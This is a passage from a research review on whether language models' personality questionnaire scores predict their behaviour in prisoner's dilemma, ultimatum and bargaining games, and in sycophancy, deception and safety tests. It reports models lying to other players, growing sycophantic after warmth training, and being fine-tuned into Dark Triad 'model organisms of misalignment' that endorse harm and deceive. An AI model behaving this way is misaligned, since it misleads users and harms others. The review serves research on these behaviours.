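Agreeableness ought to matter most when one side can gain at the other's expense. Economists study such situations with simple games, which language models can play in text. Giving a model an agreeable personality often makes it more cooperative, and an antagonistic one can stop it from cooperating at all. But nearly all of the researchers who found this assigned the trait by prompting or activation steering and never gave the model a questionnaire, so their results don't show whether a model's score predicts how it will play.

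### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents*, used the standard points:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 for you, 3 for them | 0 for you, 5 for them |
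| You defect | 5 for you, 0 for them | 1 for you, 1 for them |

Whatever the other player does, you earn more by defecting. You get 5 points instead of 3 if they cooperate, and 1 instead of 0 if they defect. But if both players reason this way, they get 1 point each when they could have had 3. In the repeated game, the same two players meet for several rounds and remember what happened, so a player who defects now may lose the other's cooperation later.

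Sakai and colleagues had models play ten rounds against five simple programs. One always cooperates, one always defects and one moves at random. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for the rest of the game. The points above give these totals for three ways of playing (the random program's are averages):

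| Opponent | Always cooperate | Always defect | Cooperate nine times, then defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 50 | 32 |
| Always defects | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Random | 15 | 30 | 16.5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 14 | 32 |
| Grim trigger | 30 | 14 | 32 |

A player who knew the opponent's strategy would score the most by cooperating with tit-for-tat and grim trigger until the last round, and defecting against the other three throughout. The prompt doesn't reveal the opponent's strategy, but it instructs the model to get as many points as possible. A model that rarely cooperates may therefore be selfish or just playing well. The same ambiguity affects the card task.

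### Personality and cooperation in people

*Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) combined 770 studies of people playing six economic games. Agreeableness correlated with cooperative or generous play at .10, or .12 after correction for measurement error. The corrected correlation was .07 in social dilemmas, the group of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma. Across all six games, openness correlated with such play at .07, and the other three Big Five traits at about zero.

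Some other traits predicted play better. Honesty-humility, which the HEXACO questionnaire adds to the usual five, correlated with play at .20. The best predictor, at .26, was social value orientation, a preference for how to divide money between oneself and someone else. Researchers measure it with hypothetical choices much like those in the games, and Thielmann and colleagues think this similarity partly explains why it predicts play better. As with stated intentions, questions close to the behavior predict it better than questions about general character.

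People who play the same game twice behave fairly consistently, with retest reliabilities of about .70 to .80. Their behavior in different games correlates at about .40, compared with .08 for risk-taking tasks in Frey and colleagues' study. People evidently have lasting habits in these games, so erratic play isn't the main reason their behavior correlates weakly with Big Five scores.

### Models that learn their own scores

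Unusually, Sakai and colleagues measured personality before the games. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 the 44-item Big Five Inventory 20 times each. The models' average agreeableness scores were almost identical, at 4.24, 4.27 and 4.27 out of 5, and higher than the 3.66 for people.

The models then played without any information about personality. GPT-3.5 cooperated fairly often even with the program that always defected and the one that moved at random. GPT-4o was more cautious with both. GPT-5 treated the constant defector much as GPT-4o did but cooperated far less with the random program. It also often cooperated until the last round and then defected, which is the best way to play against tit-for-tat and grim trigger.

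The models' agreeableness scores are so close together that they could not have predicted these differences. On each of the other four traits, the three models rank in either the same order as their cooperation with the random program or the reverse order. With only three models, a trait unrelated to cooperation would have a one-in-three chance of doing this, and the models' openness and neuroticism scores differ by less than 0.2 points. The data are far too limited to show whether native scores predict cooperation.

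Next, the researchers added each model's own scores to its prompt, with a description of each score. An agreeableness score between 3.5 and 4.5, for example, became "generally cooperative and trusting, prioritizing harmony and others' well-being". Cooperation stayed about the same or rose. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o cooperated more with the constant defector and the random program, which earned them fewer points. GPT-5 cooperated nearly all the time with the three programs that reward or allow cooperation. It cooperated only modestly more than before with the random program, and hardly more with the constant defector.

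If the scores had already described how the models played, telling the models about them should have had little effect. But the prompt also told the model to make choices that feel "natural and authentic" to its profile, which competes with the instruction to earn points. The added cooperation could come from that sentence, the word "cooperative", or both.

In a third experiment, Sakai and colleagues replaced one score at a time with 1 or 5. With agreeableness at 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with any opponent. Never cooperating earns 14 points a game against tit-for-tat, while steady cooperation earns 30, so the assigned personality overrode the goal of scoring well. GPT-3.5 also cooperated least in this condition. With agreeableness at 5, GPT-4o cooperated more with the constant defector and the random program than under any other profile, and had its lowest average payoff. GPT-5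 cooperated with these two opponents less than GPT-4o did. Changing the other traits had little effect, apart from a small effect of extraversion on GPT-3.5.

Agreeableness is also the Big Five trait most correlated with cooperation in people, but the effect sizes aren't comparable. An agreeableness score of 1 is 3.7 standard deviations below the human average, so almost nobody has one. The prompt's description of that score, which includes "strongly prioritizing self-interest and being confrontational", comes close to an instruction to defect. The descriptions of the other traits concern things like solitude, planning and worry, which don't favor either move.

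### Steering a model toward agreeableness

Such effects can occur without a description in the prompt. Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, used activation steering on Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model. They took each trait's direction from the difference between prompts that set the trait at 100 percent and at 0 percent. They assigned the traits this way, without a questionnaire.

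Their ten-round prisoner's dilemma counted years in prison, so lower totals were better. In some games the players also announced their moves beforehand, and the researchers counted a lie whenever the model's move differed from its announcement. The table gives the median rates:

| Behavior | Unsteered | Steered toward agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating with a player who always defects | .00 | .44 |
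| Forgiving a random player who cooperates after defecting | .00 | .75 |
| Retaliating when a random player defects | 1.00 | .25 |
| Lying to an altruistic player | .70 | .00 |
| Lying to a selfish player | .70 | .10 |

Steering toward conscientiousness also reduced lying, to .10 with an altruistic player and .20 with a selfish one. Some of this drop may follow from the increase in cooperation, because a model that always promises to cooperate and always does so never lies.

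When both players were agreeable, they served 60 percent fewer years between them than unsteered pairs. The largest possible reduction is 67 percent, from a combined six years a round when both players always defect to two when both always cooperate. But agreeable and conscientious players did worst when Ong and colleagues compared each player's sentence with the other's.

These results seem to conflict with the October 2026 steering study, in which directions taken from trait descriptions did not change how models played two risk games. Differences between the games may explain this. In the risk games the model answered with a number, whereas here one of the two answers was "cooperate", which is almost the definition of agreeableness. Mistral-Nemo also reasoned in writing before each move, so a friendlier tone could affect its choice. In one reply, the steered model praised the "beautiful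 pattern of cooperation" so far and then cooperated again. Ong and colleagues did not steer with random directions, which would have shown how much of the change any strong steering produces.

### Split or Steal

In Split or Steal, two players talk and then secretly choose whether to share a prize or take it. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) used the same point values as Sakai and colleagues, with "split" for cooperation and "steal" for defection. Four small open models played 20 Portuguese characters, such as a trusting student and a car salesman focused on his own profit. Their opponent was GPT-4.1 mini with no assigned character.

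The researchers wrote the characters, and Claude Opus 4.6 then labeled each one high, moderate or low on the Big Five. Again, no model answered a questionnaire, so the labels describe the text of the prompts rather than the models that played the characters.

Both players split in about 74 percent of the 2,400 rounds, and one stole while the other split in fewer than 11 percent. The "prosocial" characters, all high in agreeableness, and the "principled" ones, high in conscientiousness, cooperated most consistently. Self-interested characters stole more. Phi-4 and Ministral 3B split in every round of most of their sessions, so many of the less friendly characters can't have made much difference in those two models.

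Characters in the "analytical" group had the lowest share of mutual splits and, along with the self-interested ones, took advantage of the opponent most often. The group is defined by high openness, which in people is associated with slightly more cooperation. But the group has only two characters, and the prompts describe one as emotionally detached and the other as fond of gambling. Those details probably explain their stealing better than openness does.

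The results are also harder to interpret because the opponent had no fixed strategy and could respond to whatever the character said. Leon and colleagues report that Ministral often revealed its decision at the end of its message, before the opponent had chosen. The opponent was also slightly more likely to steal from self-interested and analytical characters than from others, so each side sometimes exploited the other.

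### Making and accepting offers

The ultimatum game measures generosity separately from the response to someone else's greed. One player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other can accept the proposal or reject it and leave both with nothing. Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026), in *When artificial minds negotiate*, gave 17 open models one of five levels of the "Dark Factor", a general tendency to pursue one's own interests at others' expense. The proposer had €40 to divide and could offer either €20 or €8.

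As proposers, the models chose the fair split 91 percent of the time when instructed to have the lowest level of the trait and 17 percent at the highest. Ferraz and colleagues compared these choices with those of 4,166 people who had filled in a questionnaire on the same trait. Each additional point on the human scale multiplied the odds of a fair offer by 0.51. The models' odds fell more steeply, by a factor of about 0.38 for each of the four steps between the lowest and highest levels. The evidence differs, however, because the human slope relates measured scores to choices, while the models' slope relates instructions to choices.

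As responders, the models accepted the €8 about 80 percent of the time at every level. Their written justifications changed with the assigned personality, and Ferraz and colleagues conclude that the prompts altered what the models said without altering their motives. That conclusion may be too strong, because a selfish player has a good reason to accept €8 instead of nothing, and a kind player may accept it to avoid hurting the proposer. In the meta-analysis by Thielmann and colleagues, the correlation between honesty-humility and acceptance was only .02. Ferraz and colleagues also describe selfish people as more likely to accept in one passage and more likely to reject in another, so it is unclear whether selfish prompts should have raised or lowered acceptance.

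### Bargaining over several rounds

Real negotiations involve counteroffers and persuasion. Noh and Chang (2024) ran an early simulation in *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games*. Copies of GPT-4 Turbo had six rounds to agree on how to divide $100, and got nothing if they failed. Each copy received a list of phrases, such as "willing to help others", that described a high or low level of one trait. None of the copies took a questionnaire.

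When a disagreeable agent reached a deal with an agreeable one, it took an average of $67 if it made the opening offer and $59 if it didn't. But disagreeable agents failed to reach a deal more often than most. An average of $67 per deal is better than a guaranteed $50 only if at least three quarters of the negotiations succeed, and overall only 64 percent did. Accommodating agents did well on average because they closed more deals.

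The advantage of being disagreeable shrank when the agents divided ten apples, ten bananas and ten crepes. One agent valued an apple at $1, a banana at $2 and a crepe at $3, and the other had the values of apples and crepes reversed. Splitting everything equally gives each agent $30 worth of food, but both get $40 if each takes all of its favorite food and they split the bananas. Cooperative agents were best at finding such trades. The same trait words can therefore help or hurt a negotiator, depending on whether there is anything to gain by trading.

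Han and colleagues' comparison of four kinds of conversation included a dispute about a refund. An agent with an assigned trait played a buyer who began by demanding a full refund, and an agent without one played the seller. By the final turns, agreeable buyers had given up more than 40 percent of the refund. Disagreeable and highly neurotic buyers gave up less than 10 percent for most of the dialogue, and buyers high in openness or extraversion had given up around 20 to 25 percent by the end.

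The adjectives for high agreeableness included "cooperative" and "compassionate", and those for low agreeableness included "argumentative" and "hostile". The researchers did not give a questionnaire themselves, but relied on earlier evidence that such prompts change questionnaire answers. When a buyer prompted to be hostile refuses to compromise, it is following the prompt.

Willingness to compromise didn't often lead to an agreement. Agreeable buyers settled 20 percent of the disputes and disagreeable ones none. All the published rates are multiples of 10 percent, so each may be based on as few as ten dialogues. The difference would then be two settlements against zero. When the agents had to agree on which artworks to rescue from a fire, agreeable ones succeeded 90 percent of the time and disagreeable ones 70 percent. Highly neurotic agents also reached agreement in 90 percent of those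 discussions, compared with 30 percent for calm ones, although they had barely moved from their positions in the refund dispute. How a trait word affects bargaining depends on what the agents are bargaining over.

### Agents compared with people in disputes

Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, compared agents with people in a similar dispute, over a jersey that a buyer had ordered for a sick nephew. They used 248 dialogues between people, with personality data for both sides, and simulated 250 with each of four models. The simulated buyers and sellers received Big Five profiles drawn to match the human distribution. The researchers described these profiles with graded adjectives, a method from another early negotiation simulation, by Huang and Hadfi (2024).

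GPT-4.1 came closest to people in its overall language use and its expression of anger, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest in its mix of strategies, such as appealing to facts or making threats. All four models expressed more anger than people did. On the researchers' measure, GPT-4.1's average was about 1.6 times the human average, and Claude's about 2.3 times.

The models also differed greatly. Agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash walked away from 53 percent of the disputes, and those based on Claude from almost none. Since all four models received personality profiles drawn from the same distribution, the profiles are unlikely to explain a difference this large. It must come mostly from the models themselves or from how they interpret the profiles.

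In this study, the people's traits were measured and the agents' traits were assigned, but Kwon and colleagues compared the groups as wholes. A model could match the human average for anger even if its agreeable agents were the angriest. Testing whether scores predict behavior would require checking whether people and agents with higher agreeableness conceded more.

### The missing test of native scores

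As with posts and stories, a score measured under a trait prompt would add little information beyond the prompt itself. A native score could add more, but no one seems to have published a test of whether native scores predict play in these games across many models. Sakai and colleagues came closest, testing three models and finding no correlation between score and play. Ferraz and colleagues used their personality descriptions only as instructions because they think language models can't meaningfully complete trait questionnaires.

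Language models differ widely in how often they cooperate, so questionnaire scores have variation to predict. Before any steering, Ong and colleagues found median cooperation rates of .70 for Llama 3.1 8B and .10 for Gemma 2 9B. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports equally large differences. Humans usually cooperate 20 to 50 percent of the time in prisoner's dilemma studies, but every model in that comparison either cooperated far more often than humans or didn't cooperate at all.

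Such extreme play makes comparing models much more useful than comparing runs of the same model, but comparing models would require a large sample. An 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of .10, the uncorrected human figure for agreeableness, would require nearly 800 models. With 50 models, the correlation would have to be about .39 for the same chance. A questionnaire modeled on social value orientation, which asks how the model would divide money, would be more likely to reveal a correlation than a Big Five questionnaire, but detecting even the human correlation of .26 would require more than 110 models.

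## Sycophancy, deception and harmful compliance

The agreeableness that makes a model cooperate in a game could also make it a bad adviser, by leading it to agree with whatever a user believes. People who score high on antagonistic traits tend to lie and exploit others more, and models that score high might too. A company that gives its chatbot a character would therefore like to know whether questionnaire scores predict sycophancy, deception or willingness to help with harmful requests. As with cooperation, nearly all the evidence comes from models with induced personalities.

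### 275 characters and a user who wants agreement

The largest study of agreeableness and sycophancy, *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, April 2026), tested 13 open models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. The researchers wrote 275 short character descriptions, including a private equity partner who strips the assets of failing factories and a therapist who helps victims of domestic abuse. Each model rated how well 40 statements about trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy described each character. Half of the statements were reverse-keyed, and the researchers converted the total to an agreeableness score between 0 and 1.

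The model then played each character and replied to 4,950 messages in which a user gave an opinion, such as that schools should abolish grades, and asked for agreement. The messages covered 33 topics, from parenting to conspiracy theories. Agreeing scored 1, disagreeing scored 0, and partly agreeing or disagreeing scored 0.5. A character's sycophancy rate was its average score over all the messages.

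In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable characters had significantly higher rates. The table shows six of the 13, with each model's characters split into a less agreeable half and a more agreeable half. The last column is each model's default rate, with no character assigned.

| Model | Correlation | Less agreeable half | More agreeable half | No character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | .87 | .01 | .09 | .36 |
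| OLMo 3 7B | .85 | .03 | .09 | .12 |
| Mistral 7B | .57 | .25 | .33 | .46 |
| MiniCPM4 8B | .22 | .39 | .42 | .48 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −.20 | .62 | .57 | .37 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −.48 | .41 | .40 | .39 |

The paper's abstract gives the largest difference between the halves as 2.33 standard deviations, in SmolLM3 3B. The results table gives 0.46 for that model and a largest difference of 1.28, in OLMo 3 7B. The table's figures are better to use because they agree with the detailed statistics.

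A correlation of .87 suggests that agreeableness almost determines sycophancy, yet the two halves of Llama's characters differ by only eight percentage points. The correlation is so high because each rate averages thousands of replies, which removes nearly all the noise. For a single reply,

r for one reply = r for the averages × (spread of the characters' rates ÷ spread of single replies)

This is about .87 × .08 ÷ .22, or .32, with Llama's figures and about .16 with Mistral's. The true values are somewhat higher because partial agreement makes single replies less spread out than this assumes. One reply from a character is therefore roughly as hard to predict as one act by a person, and averaging helps here, as Epstein found it does in people.

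The negative result for GPT-OSS 20B comes from a difference of 1.5 percentage points. Shah and colleagues suggest that larger models may resist the link between personality and sycophancy, but GPT-OSS 20B was the only model they tested with more than 8 billion parameters. It normally reasons before it answers, and they cut off every reply at 150 tokens (short pieces of text), so they may have scored unfinished reasoning instead of an answer in some cases.

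### Less sycophantic than the default

Most characters made the models less sycophantic. Llama 3.1 8B had a sycophancy rate of .36 with no character and an average of .05 with one. Even a character with the highest possible agreeableness score would have a predicted rate of only about .24 on the researchers' regression line (−.11 + .35 × 1). The average rate fell in the nine models in which agreeableness and sycophancy were positively correlated, and stayed about the same or rose in the other four, with the largest rise in Gemma 3 1B.

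Shah and colleagues think an explicit persona anchors a model's behavior. The persona may also give the model opinions. A private equity partner persona, for example, comes with views about wealth and work, so a model using it has more reason than a generic assistant to contradict a user on either.

If so, some of the agreement that counts as sycophancy may be sincere. A gentle therapist might agree that schools should abolish grades because such a person would think so. The scoring doesn't distinguish this from flattery. Pairing each message with one that expresses the opposite opinion would help, since a flatterer would agree with both.

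These results don't necessarily conflict with the 12-model study, in which an agreeable persona barely changed how often models gave in to a user. That study compared the agreeable persona with an ordinary system prompt, while the correlations here compare characters with one another. If Shah and colleagues had compared Llama's more agreeable characters with its default, they would have found the characters less sycophantic.

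The two studies differ in other ways. The 275 characters range from ruthless to saintly, and a wide range raises a correlation. The model also gives its first reaction to an opinion in the messages, whereas in the earlier test it was asked to abandon an answer it had already given to a moral dilemma.

The agreeableness score also differs from a self-report, because Llama rated a description of a character and then played that character. The correlation of .87 shows that Llama's rating of a character predicts how Llama will play it, which could help someone who writes characters for chatbots. It doesn't show that a model's description of its own personality predicts its behavior.

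### Training a model to be warm

Fine-tuning can make a model friendlier without giving it a character to play. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in Nature, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping their content. They then trained five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the models had become warmer, as did a program that scores how much a text sounds like it was written to a friend rather than a stranger.

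The researchers then asked the original and warm models questions with known answers about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models' error rates were higher by an average of 7.4 percentage points. When the user also stated a wrong belief, the difference grew to 11 points. Well over half of that difference was present even when the user stated no belief, so warmth seems to have made the models less accurate in general as well as more sycophantic. The difference was similar, at 11.9 points, when a user mentioned feeling sad but expressed no belief.

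Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the five models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than the originals'. Warmth, or something that comes with it in the rewritten replies, therefore probably caused the extra mistakes.

The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the original models, so a trait that affects sycophancy need not affect harmful compliance.

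Warmth increased sycophancy here, though most of the 275 characters reduced it, because the warm models were still assistants. Their friendlier manner made them more likely to please the user, and they had no biography or opinions of their own that might lead them to disagree. Ibrahim and colleagues also asked for warmth in a system prompt, and the effects were smaller and less consistent. This fits the weak effect of the short agreeable persona in the 12-model study.

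None of these models filled in a questionnaire, so the experiment can't show whether a higher agreeableness score would have predicted their behavior. Agreeableness may not be the best trait to ask about. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, compared activation directions in four small models and found that the direction for sycophancy was closest to the one for extraversion, but they did not test the models' behavior.

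### Models trained on dark answers

Psychologists group Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy as the Dark Triad. Machiavellian people manipulate others strategically, narcissistic people feel superior and entitled, and psychopathic people are callous and impulsive. The Short Dark Triad questionnaire measures each trait with nine items. *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2023) found that a Machiavellian prompt made two models of the time choose deception more often, but the study did not give them a questionnaire.

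In March 2026, Lulla, Collins and colleagues published *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, which measured both questionnaire scores and choices. They fine-tuned seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, on extreme answers to longer questionnaires about the three Dark Triad traits. They made four variants of each model, one for each trait and one for all three together. The training sets had only 36 to about 140 items and shared none with the Short Dark Triad.

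The variants then took the Short Dark Triad and answered moral dilemmas about whether to harm someone. In half of the dilemmas, the benefit was too small to justify the harm by any common moral standard. The variants also played a game in which they knew the payoffs of two options and advised a player who didn't. In three of the six rounds, lying would earn the variant more at the other player's expense.

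| Training | Average dark-trait score (1 to 5) | Unjustified harm endorsed | Lies told (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.51 | 22% | 1.03 |
| Machiavellianism | 3.89 | 54% | 1.43 |
| All three traits | 3.77 | 44% | 1.44 |
| Psychopathy | 3.66 | 50% | 1.53 |
| Narcissism | 3.62 | 40% | 1.62 |

(The first column of numbers averages the three published trait scores.)

Training raised all three measures. Training the models only on self-descriptions also changed their choices, whereas the steering experiments on risk suggested that one can change how a model describes itself without changing its choices.

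However, the training material resembled the tests more closely than a broad trait would. One Machiavellianism item condemns all lying, and the model was trained to disagree strongly with it. Another is about willingness to cheat when there is little chance of getting caught. Lulla and colleagues are right that the items contain no instructions to deceive, but a model trained to approve of lying has learned something specific about how to play a game that rewards lies.

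The questionnaire scores distinguished trained models from untrained ones, but they did not predict deception among the four trained variants. The variant with the highest average score told the fewest lies, and the one with the lowest score told the most. The difference of 0.19 lies is about one standard error, so this reversal may be due to chance. All four variants scored highest on Machiavellianism, whichever trait the researchers had trained, so the questionnaire did not distinguish the kinds of training either.

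Training also affected the questionnaire scores more than the behavior. Across all the variants, including a set trained on the opposite answers, the type of training explained 65 percent of the variation in overall dark-trait scores and 32 percent of the variation in lies. It explained only 5 percent of the variation in how often a model told the truth when the truth helped the other player.

Some of the change in behavior could be due to damage from the training. Lulla and colleagues report that the trained models had become worse at following instructions in general. A model that picked one of the two messages at random would tell an average of 1.5 lies in three rounds, and the four variants told between 1.43 and 1.62. It would also endorse unjustified harm half of the time, close to the rate for two of the variants. But random answers can't explain the results on the other dilemmas, in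 which harming someone would prevent something worse. Endorsement in those dilemmas rose from 50 percent, the rate expected by chance, to between 68 and 72 percent.

The researchers also gave the questionnaires and games to people, and they conclude that the models' behavior closely mirrored human patterns, but those human patterns are weak. In 277 people, lying in the game was associated with narcissism, as it was in the models, but only slightly. A statistical model that estimated narcissism from all the other measures did worse on new people than guessing the average score for everyone.

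### Exploitation without deception?

In May 2026, a member of the same team reported an experiment with activation steering on Llama 3.3 70B. Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, each of which tends to respond to one recognizable idea. They strengthened three features at a time and chose them in two ways:

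- **By contrast:** The model answered questionnaire items as a dark character and as a kind one. The researchers picked the features that differed most between the two sets of answers.
- **By label:** They searched the features' text labels for words such as "narcissistic".

For comparison, they also gave the unsteered model a Machiavellian persona prompt. The model answered the Short Dark Triad and 12 questions about everyday situations, such as whether to take credit for a team's work. Both used a 1-to-5 scale, with higher numbers for darker answers.

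| Condition | Short Dark Triad | Everyday situations |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.56 | 1.38 |
| Features chosen by contrast | 3.31 | 2.15 |
| Features chosen by label | 2.96 | 1.33 |
| Persona prompt | 4.66 | 4.83 |

The contrast features raised both scores. The score on everyday situations rose by 0.77 points, about a fifth of the scale. Berg and Lulla report this effect as 10.62 standard deviations, which is enormous by the usual standards of psychology, but they calculated the standard deviation across five nearly identical runs of one model.

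The increase came mainly from exploitation, self-promotion and aggression. The scores for taking credit for the team's work and for reporting a colleague's mistake for personal advantage both rose from 2 to 4. The scores on two questions about deception, one on hiding a car's defect from a buyer and one on letting a colleague take the blame, stayed at 1. The model's answers in a lying game like the one in the fine-tuning study didn't change either. Berg and Lulla infer that exploitation and deception depend on different mechanisms in the model, perhaps because safety training has concentrated on deception.

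The lying game is poor evidence for this because it can't show whether the model has become more willing to lie. When the researchers swapped the payoffs of the two options, the model still recommended the same option, so it seems to have been giving a default answer regardless of who would gain.

The persona prompt supports this doubt. It didn't change the answers in the game, but it raised the average for everyday situations to 4.83. If both deception questions had stayed at 1, the highest possible average would have been (10 × 5 + 2 × 1) ÷ 12 = 4.33. The prompt must therefore have changed the model's answers about deception, and the game didn't detect it. The only good evidence left for a separate mechanism is that the two deception questions resisted steering. The fine-tuning study's counts of lies may have the same weakness as the game for some models.

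The features chosen by label raised the questionnaire score but not the score for everyday situations. Trait descriptions had a similar effect in the October 2026 risk study. In moral dilemmas, however, the label features raised the endorsement of unjustified harm from 20 to 46 percent, almost as much as the contrast features did (48 percent). This contradicts Berg and Lulla's conclusion that such features change only self-report. Steering toward kindness also raised the endorsement of harm, to 40 percent, so the dilemmas may respond to any strong steering. Berg and Lulla report no test with random features, which would have shown whether they do.

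The everyday situations may also not measure behavior at all. The model answered with a number, under a system prompt that described the task as a personality questionnaire. Its answers are closer to stated intentions, which should be easier than actions to change along with a questionnaire score.

### Personality types and safety tests

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for links between personality and several kinds of safety in an earlier study, *The Better Angels of Machine Personality*. They used the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, which sorts people into 16 types by four either-or preferences, such as extraversion or introversion and thinking or feeling. Other researchers had fine-tuned a Chinese and an English model toward each of the 16 types. Zhang and colleagues gave each of these 32 variants the questionnaire 30 times, because the order of the answer options made single results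 unreliable. They then tested the variants for toxic language, stereotypes and judgments about privacy.

Questionnaire scores were associated with differences in safety, but these differences often varied between Chinese and English, so it is unclear which result to expect from a third model. Variants that leaned toward "feeling" produced less toxic text in both languages, but did worse on privacy and stereotypes in Chinese and better in English. Variants that leaned toward "perceiving", a preference for staying flexible over planning, did better on privacy in Chinese and worse in English.

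The researchers also measured how often the English variants complied with harmful prompts designed to get around their safety training. Extraverted, intuitive and feeling variants complied more often. For extraversion, the increase ranged from about 1.5 to 16 percent, depending on the kind of prompt.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by analogy with people, suggesting that extraverts care more about interaction and that feeling types are more accommodating. But when they compared 11 models before and after alignment training, which is meant to make models safer, eight had become more extraverted. This makes the explanation doubtful, because if extraversion made a model easier to misuse, the training would have tended to make those eight less safe. Each variant was also trained on different texts, and something else in those texts may have affected both its type and its safety.

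Activation steering gave somewhat better evidence of a causal link. Steering one variant from judging toward perceiving improved its results by about 43 percent for privacy and 10 percent for fairness, though its language became more toxic. But this was one of only three such cases, and a questionnaire score may not predict a safety score in an unsteered model even if steering changes both.

### Forecasting deception from native scores

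No published study appears to use native questionnaire scores to predict which models will deceive. Lulla and colleagues came closest, since they gave their seven models both the Short Dark Triad and the lying game before any fine-tuning. They published group averages but did not relate the two measures, and with seven models they could have detected only a very strong relationship.

Testing more models would solve that problem, but not the problem that a respondent who is willing to deceive may also deceive on the questionnaire. For this reason, Lulla and colleagues distrust self-reports of dark traits in people and recommend adding behavioral tests. A model's low score on Machiavellianism could likewise mean either that it seldom deceives or that it recognizes the items.

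## How study design shapes the result

Correlations between questionnaire scores and behavior range from .67 to below zero, partly because researchers designed their experiments differently. The table compares the main designs. Numbers in the last column are correlations unless marked otherwise.

| Study | What varies | Questionnaire | Behavior | Session | Who or what scores the behavior | Result |
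|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serapio-García and colleagues | 2,250 personas per model | Big Five | Social media posts | Separate | Personality-rating software | .67 |
| Han and colleagues | 27 runs of each of 12 models | Big Five, self-regulation | Five tasks | Separate | Fixed rules | 52% of significant links in the human direction |
| Kocielnik and colleagues, June 2026 | 27 settings of each of 11 models | Intentions | Four tasks | Both | Fixed rules | .47 same session, .21 separate (without the bias task) |
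| Kocielnik and colleagues, October 2026 | Steering directions in each of 4 models | Big Five, DOSPERT | Two risk games | Separate | Answer probabilities | Trait descriptions changed answers, not choices |
| Seoul National University | Five traits within each of 8 models | Big Five | Preferences among fixed replies | Separate | Reply probabilities | .26 |
| Contreras | 25 models | Chatbot habits | Replies to 20 prompts | Separate | 151 people | .09 |
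| Yang and colleagues | 14 models | Big Five | 11 decisions | Separate | GPT-5.4 | About 0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | About 65 models | Big Five | Steps taken by agents | Separate | Software and a language model | −.20 to .12 |

Most of these studies differ in several ways at once, so comparing two studies can't show which difference matters. Only the June 2026 experiment changed the questionnaire, the session and the source of variation one at a time.

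### Differences within and between models

The source of variation matters because the same data can give opposite answers. Suppose that researchers give two models three personas each, measure every persona's agreeableness from 1 to 5, and record how often it cooperates:

- Model A's personas score 2, 3 and 4, and cooperate at rates of .5, .6 and .7.
- Model B's personas score 3, 4 and 5, and cooperate at rates of .1, .2 and .3.

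Within each model, the correlation is 1. But model A averages a score of 3 and a rate of .6, while model B averages 4 and .2, so the correlation between the model averages is −1. (Two points always give 1 or −1, so only the sign is informative.) Pooling all six personas gives −.16. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

All of these numbers are correct, but they apply to different decisions. A developer choosing a persona for model A should use the correlation within that model and pick the persona with the highest score. A customer choosing between the two models needs the correlation between models instead, because the model with the higher score is the less cooperative one.

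A regression can separate the two:

behavior = constant + *w* × (score − model's average score) + *b* × model's average score

In the example, *w* is .1 and *b* is −.4. When Kocielnik and colleagues ran this analysis on their same-session Big Five data, all eight values of *w* were between −.05 and .05, while *b* ranged from −.96 to .68. With 11 models, most values of *b* are very uncertain. For example, the estimate of .68 for conscientiousness and honesty has a confidence interval from −.26 to 1.63. A researcher who looked only within models would conclude that the scores predict nothing, even though the comparison between models is unresolved.

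For the intention questionnaire in separate conversations, *b* was .00 on the card task, sycophancy and bias. The scoring guarantees this result, so it is not evidence against using stated intentions to choose between models. A model's match scores for the two opposite policies always add up to 1, so every model averages .5 and there are no differences between models for a questionnaire to predict.

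### What repeated runs contain

Repeated runs of one model use the same weights, so they should have the same traits. Differences between runs must come from random sampling or from the settings.

The 27 runs that Han and colleagues collected for each model covered only nine different settings, and their regressions controlled for average differences between temperatures and between prompts. This removes much of what a questionnaire session and its matching task session shared. Most of the remaining variation is random, and random variation in one conversation can't predict random variation in another. Repeats at a low temperature may also be nearly identical, and counting them as separate cases makes chance patterns look significant. This may explain some of the 24 percent of links that reached significance.

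The differences between runs are also tiny. In the June data, a model's agreeableness score typically varied by .13 points around its own average on a 1-to-5 scale. The score averages nine items, so changing one answer by one point moves it by .11. The scores barely repeated from one matched session to the next, but they ranked the 11 models quite consistently, with a consistency index between .83 and .96 for the Big Five, where 1 is perfect. A questionnaire can therefore measure differences between models dependably even when the variation within each model is almost pure noise.

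### Enough independent cases

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation *r* at the usual 5 percent level, a study needs roughly

n = 3 + (2.80 ÷ z)², where z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

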